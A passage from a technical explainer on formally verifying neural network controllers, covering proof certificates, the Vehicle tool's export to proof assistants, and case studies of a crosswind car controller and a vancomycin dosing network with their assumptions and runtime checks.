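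A quantised network therefore needs its own proof. Existing methods use either integer linear programming or SMT solvers that reason about individual bits. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver is enough for some networks whose weights have only two possible values. The best way to handle quantisation during verification is an open problem, according to Daggitt and colleagues' 2025 paper on Vehicle.

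### Proof certificates

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming error. To guard against this, it can output a certificate for a much simpler program to check. For N, a certificate could list the three cases from the earlier case analysis and state how to combine the input limits in each:

| Case | What is true of y | Limits to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
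| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 | twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the second column follows from the network's weights. It then adds up the limits and compares the total with 2.5. If it calculates with fractions, it makes no rounding errors.

Marabou can produce certificates for networks with ReLUs and several other piecewise linear activation functions. Its built-in checker uses floats, so it can make rounding errors too. A second checker, written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of soundness. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the exact arithmetic makes it slower.

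Certificates can also be long. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits per network to prove Property 1 of ACAS Xu, so a certificate based on that search would have about as many cases.

A valid certificate removes the need to trust the verifier. But if the certificate describes the network in real numbers, it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program, so the disguised version of N would also have a valid certificate.

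### From the network's bound to the system's safety

Suppose the deployed network does satisfy its bound. Someone still has to show that the bound keeps the whole system safe. Daggitt and colleagues divide this task into two proofs. Let g be the trained network, S the software around it and W a model of the physical world, so that W(S(g)) is the complete system. Let Φ be the safety property of the system and ψ a property of the network alone. The two proofs are

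ψ(g)

for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

A neural network verifier handles the first. A person usually writes the second in a proof assistant, without referring to the network's weights. Together the two imply Φ(W(S(g))).

A refinement type checker handles function calls the same way. Here ψ is the network's type and the rest of the system is the caller. If developers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the first proof.

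The main alternative is to analyse the network and its surroundings together, by computing every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Existing tools do this automatically, but can rarely go beyond a few hundred steps. Dividing the work into two proofs can give a guarantee that holds for any number of steps.

### Keeping a car on the road

The car in a crosswind shows how the second proof works. The car has to stay within 3 metres of the centre line while the wind speed changes by up to 1 per time step. If the current and previous sensor readings, x0 and x1, are between −3.25 and 3.25, ψ requires the controller's output f(x) to satisfy

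|f(x) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25

The expression 2·x0 − x1 predicts the next reading if the car keeps moving at its present rate, and f(x) corrects that movement.

Daggitt and colleagues prove by induction that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The central step is short. Let p0 and p1 be the car's true current and previous positions. Its last movement, p0 − p1, was the sum of its sideways velocity and the wind speed. In the next step, the controller changes the velocity by f(x) and the wind speed changes by some amount d, so the next position is

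p0 + (p0 − p1) + f(x) + d = (2·p0 − p1 + f(x)) + d

The controller works with readings instead of true positions. Since each reading is off by at most 0.25, 2·x0 − x1 differs from 2·p0 − p1 by at most 0.75. The next position is therefore less than

1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3

metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, as ψ requires, and the argument applies again. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, the wind can move it at most 1 metre in the first step, so it never leaves the road.

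The bound of 1.25 leaves no margin for rounding error. Suppose the true positions are 1 and then 2, and the sensor reports 1.25 and then 1.75. The controller may return −1.01, because −1.01 + 2 × 1.75 − 1.25 = 1.24. If the wind then changes by 1, the car moves to 2.99 metres, just inside the edge. A rounding error could therefore push the car past the edge if the network's output came close enough to the bound. Proving a bound of 1.24 instead of 1.25 would allow for rounding errors of up to 0.01.

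### Exporting the property to a proof assistant

The first proof comes from a verifier and the second from a proof assistant, so someone has to make sure that both are about the same ψ. Vehicle's compiler translates one specification for both tools. The 2026 version supports four proof assistants, including Rocq, which is the new name of Coq. In each case, the exported file contains a function without a definition, which represents the network, and the statement that this function satisfies ψ:

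| Proof assistant | How the exported file states ψ | Can detect a changed network file |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | As a claim that Vehicle confirms when Agda checks the file | Yes |
| Rocq | As an axiom, a statement accepted without proof | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | As a local assumption that theorems can use | No |
| Imandra | As an axiom | No |

To detect changes to the network, Vehicle stores the verifier's result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof fails. Agda can check the hash every time the user edits the proof, without rerunning the verifier.

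None of the four proof assistants checks that the network satisfies ψ, so they all depend on the verifier and on Vehicle's translation. The Rocq file printed in Daggitt and colleagues' appendix appears to contain a translation error, though they consider such errors unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. The car's software should normalise each reading x as (x + 4)/8, and the printed Agda and Imandra files do this. The Rocq file has x + 4/8, which only adds 0.5 to x. A safety proof that used only the axiom would still go through, but the axiom would no longer state what the verifier had proved. Their pen-and-paper proof that an earlier stage of the translation preserves meaning doesn't cover the final step, which writes the code for each proof assistant.

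### A controller for antibiotic doses

Daggitt and colleagues also applied the method to a medical device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes this case study in more detail. The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and about 9,100 weights and biases. Its five inputs are the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and its single output is the next dose. The system property Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

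The model of the body treats it as a single container that absorbs and eliminates the drug at fixed rates. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·ka/(V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

where ka is the absorption rate, ke the elimination rate and V the volume. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. In the exported file that Daggitt and colleagues print, ka is 4.5, ke is 3.5, V is 10 and the safe limit is 30. With these numbers, the peak is about 0.0415 times the dose. If the current concentration is c, the main part of ψ is therefore

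c + 0.0415·f(c) ≤ 30

The dose has the dependent refinement type {d : 0 ≤ d ≤ (30 − c)/0.0415}. The largest permitted dose is about 720 when c is 0 and about 240 when c is 20.

This condition is enough if each dose reaches its peak before the next one is due. The concentration from earlier doses can then only fall, and the new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays below 30 after this dose and, by the same argument, after every later one. The full proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq, partly because it involves derivatives and exponentials. The peak generally involves irrational numbers, so Vehicle uses slightly rounded values, and the Rocq proof shows that the rounding is in the safe direction. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a system with a neural controller and continuous dynamics stays safe indefinitely.

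#### What Marabou proved

Marabou doesn't handle strict inequalities correctly, so Sirman and colleagues had to adjust the specification. It searches for violations, and a violation of "at most 30" is "more than 30", a strict inequality. They therefore required the total to be strictly below 30. But no positive dose can meet this requirement when the concentration is already 30, so they split the property:

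- If the concentration is between 0 and 29.7, the total after the new dose stays below 30.
- If it is between 29.7 and 30, the dose is below 0.001.
- The dose is always positive.

All three apply to temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Sirman and colleagues treat a dose below 0.001 as zero, so the device's software has to do the same.

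#### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only overdoses. A network that always returned a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy all three properties and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients, with doses chosen by a simple rule, and did not evaluate how well it doses. They say they aimed to show that a network could meet the specification.

The model of the body is also much simpler than a patient. It assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The rates and the volume also vary between patients. If the true volume were 8 instead of 10, the largest dose permitted at zero concentration would raise the concentration to 37.5. The Rocq proof works for any distinct positive rates, but Marabou must recheck the network for each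 new set of values.

Another gap is that the total concentration in the theorem includes only the doses that the controller gives. It leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood, even though the first dose takes that drug into account.

### Checks in the running program

A program can test many of these assumptions while it runs:

| What the guarantee relies on | Check |
|---|---|
| The program runs the network that the verifier checked | Compare the file's hash at start-up |
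| Conversion, normalisation and hardware change the output by less than the margin | Run stored inputs at start-up and compare the outputs with stored results |
| The verifier's result and its translation are correct | Test every output against ψ |
| The input belongs to the input set | Test every input before calling the network |
| The wind and the sensor behave as the car's model assumes | Compare each new reading with the prediction 2·x0 − x1 + f(x) |
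| The drug model fits the patient | Compare measured concentrations with predicted ones |
| Earlier doses have passed their peaks | Refuse to give a dose before the minimum interval has passed |

The input test should also reject a NaN, which a faulty calculation can produce. Every ordinary comparison with a NaN is false, so a test that rejects readings below −3.25 or above 3.25 would let it through. The program should instead accept a reading only if it is at least −3.25 and at most 3.25.

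For the car, the model implies that a new reading differs from its prediction by at most 2 metres, with 1 for the wind and up to 1 for errors in the three readings. A larger difference proves that the wind or the sensor error has exceeded its assumed limit. Either can also exceed its limit without pushing the difference above 2 metres. For example, if the wind changed by 1.5 while the sensor was accurate, the difference would be only 1.5.

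The program also needs a response for each failed check. If a reading is outside the input set, the proof no longer applies, and the car needs a separate emergency procedure. If the reading is inside the set but the network's output violates ψ, the program can return x1 − 2·x0 instead, which always satisfies ψ because it makes f(x) + 2·x0 − x1 equal 0. Since the second proof covers every function that satisfies ψ, it also covers a controller that switches between the network and this formula. Similarly, a dose of zero always satisfies the limit on the drug's concentration, so the device can withhold a dose without breaking the guarantee against overdoses.
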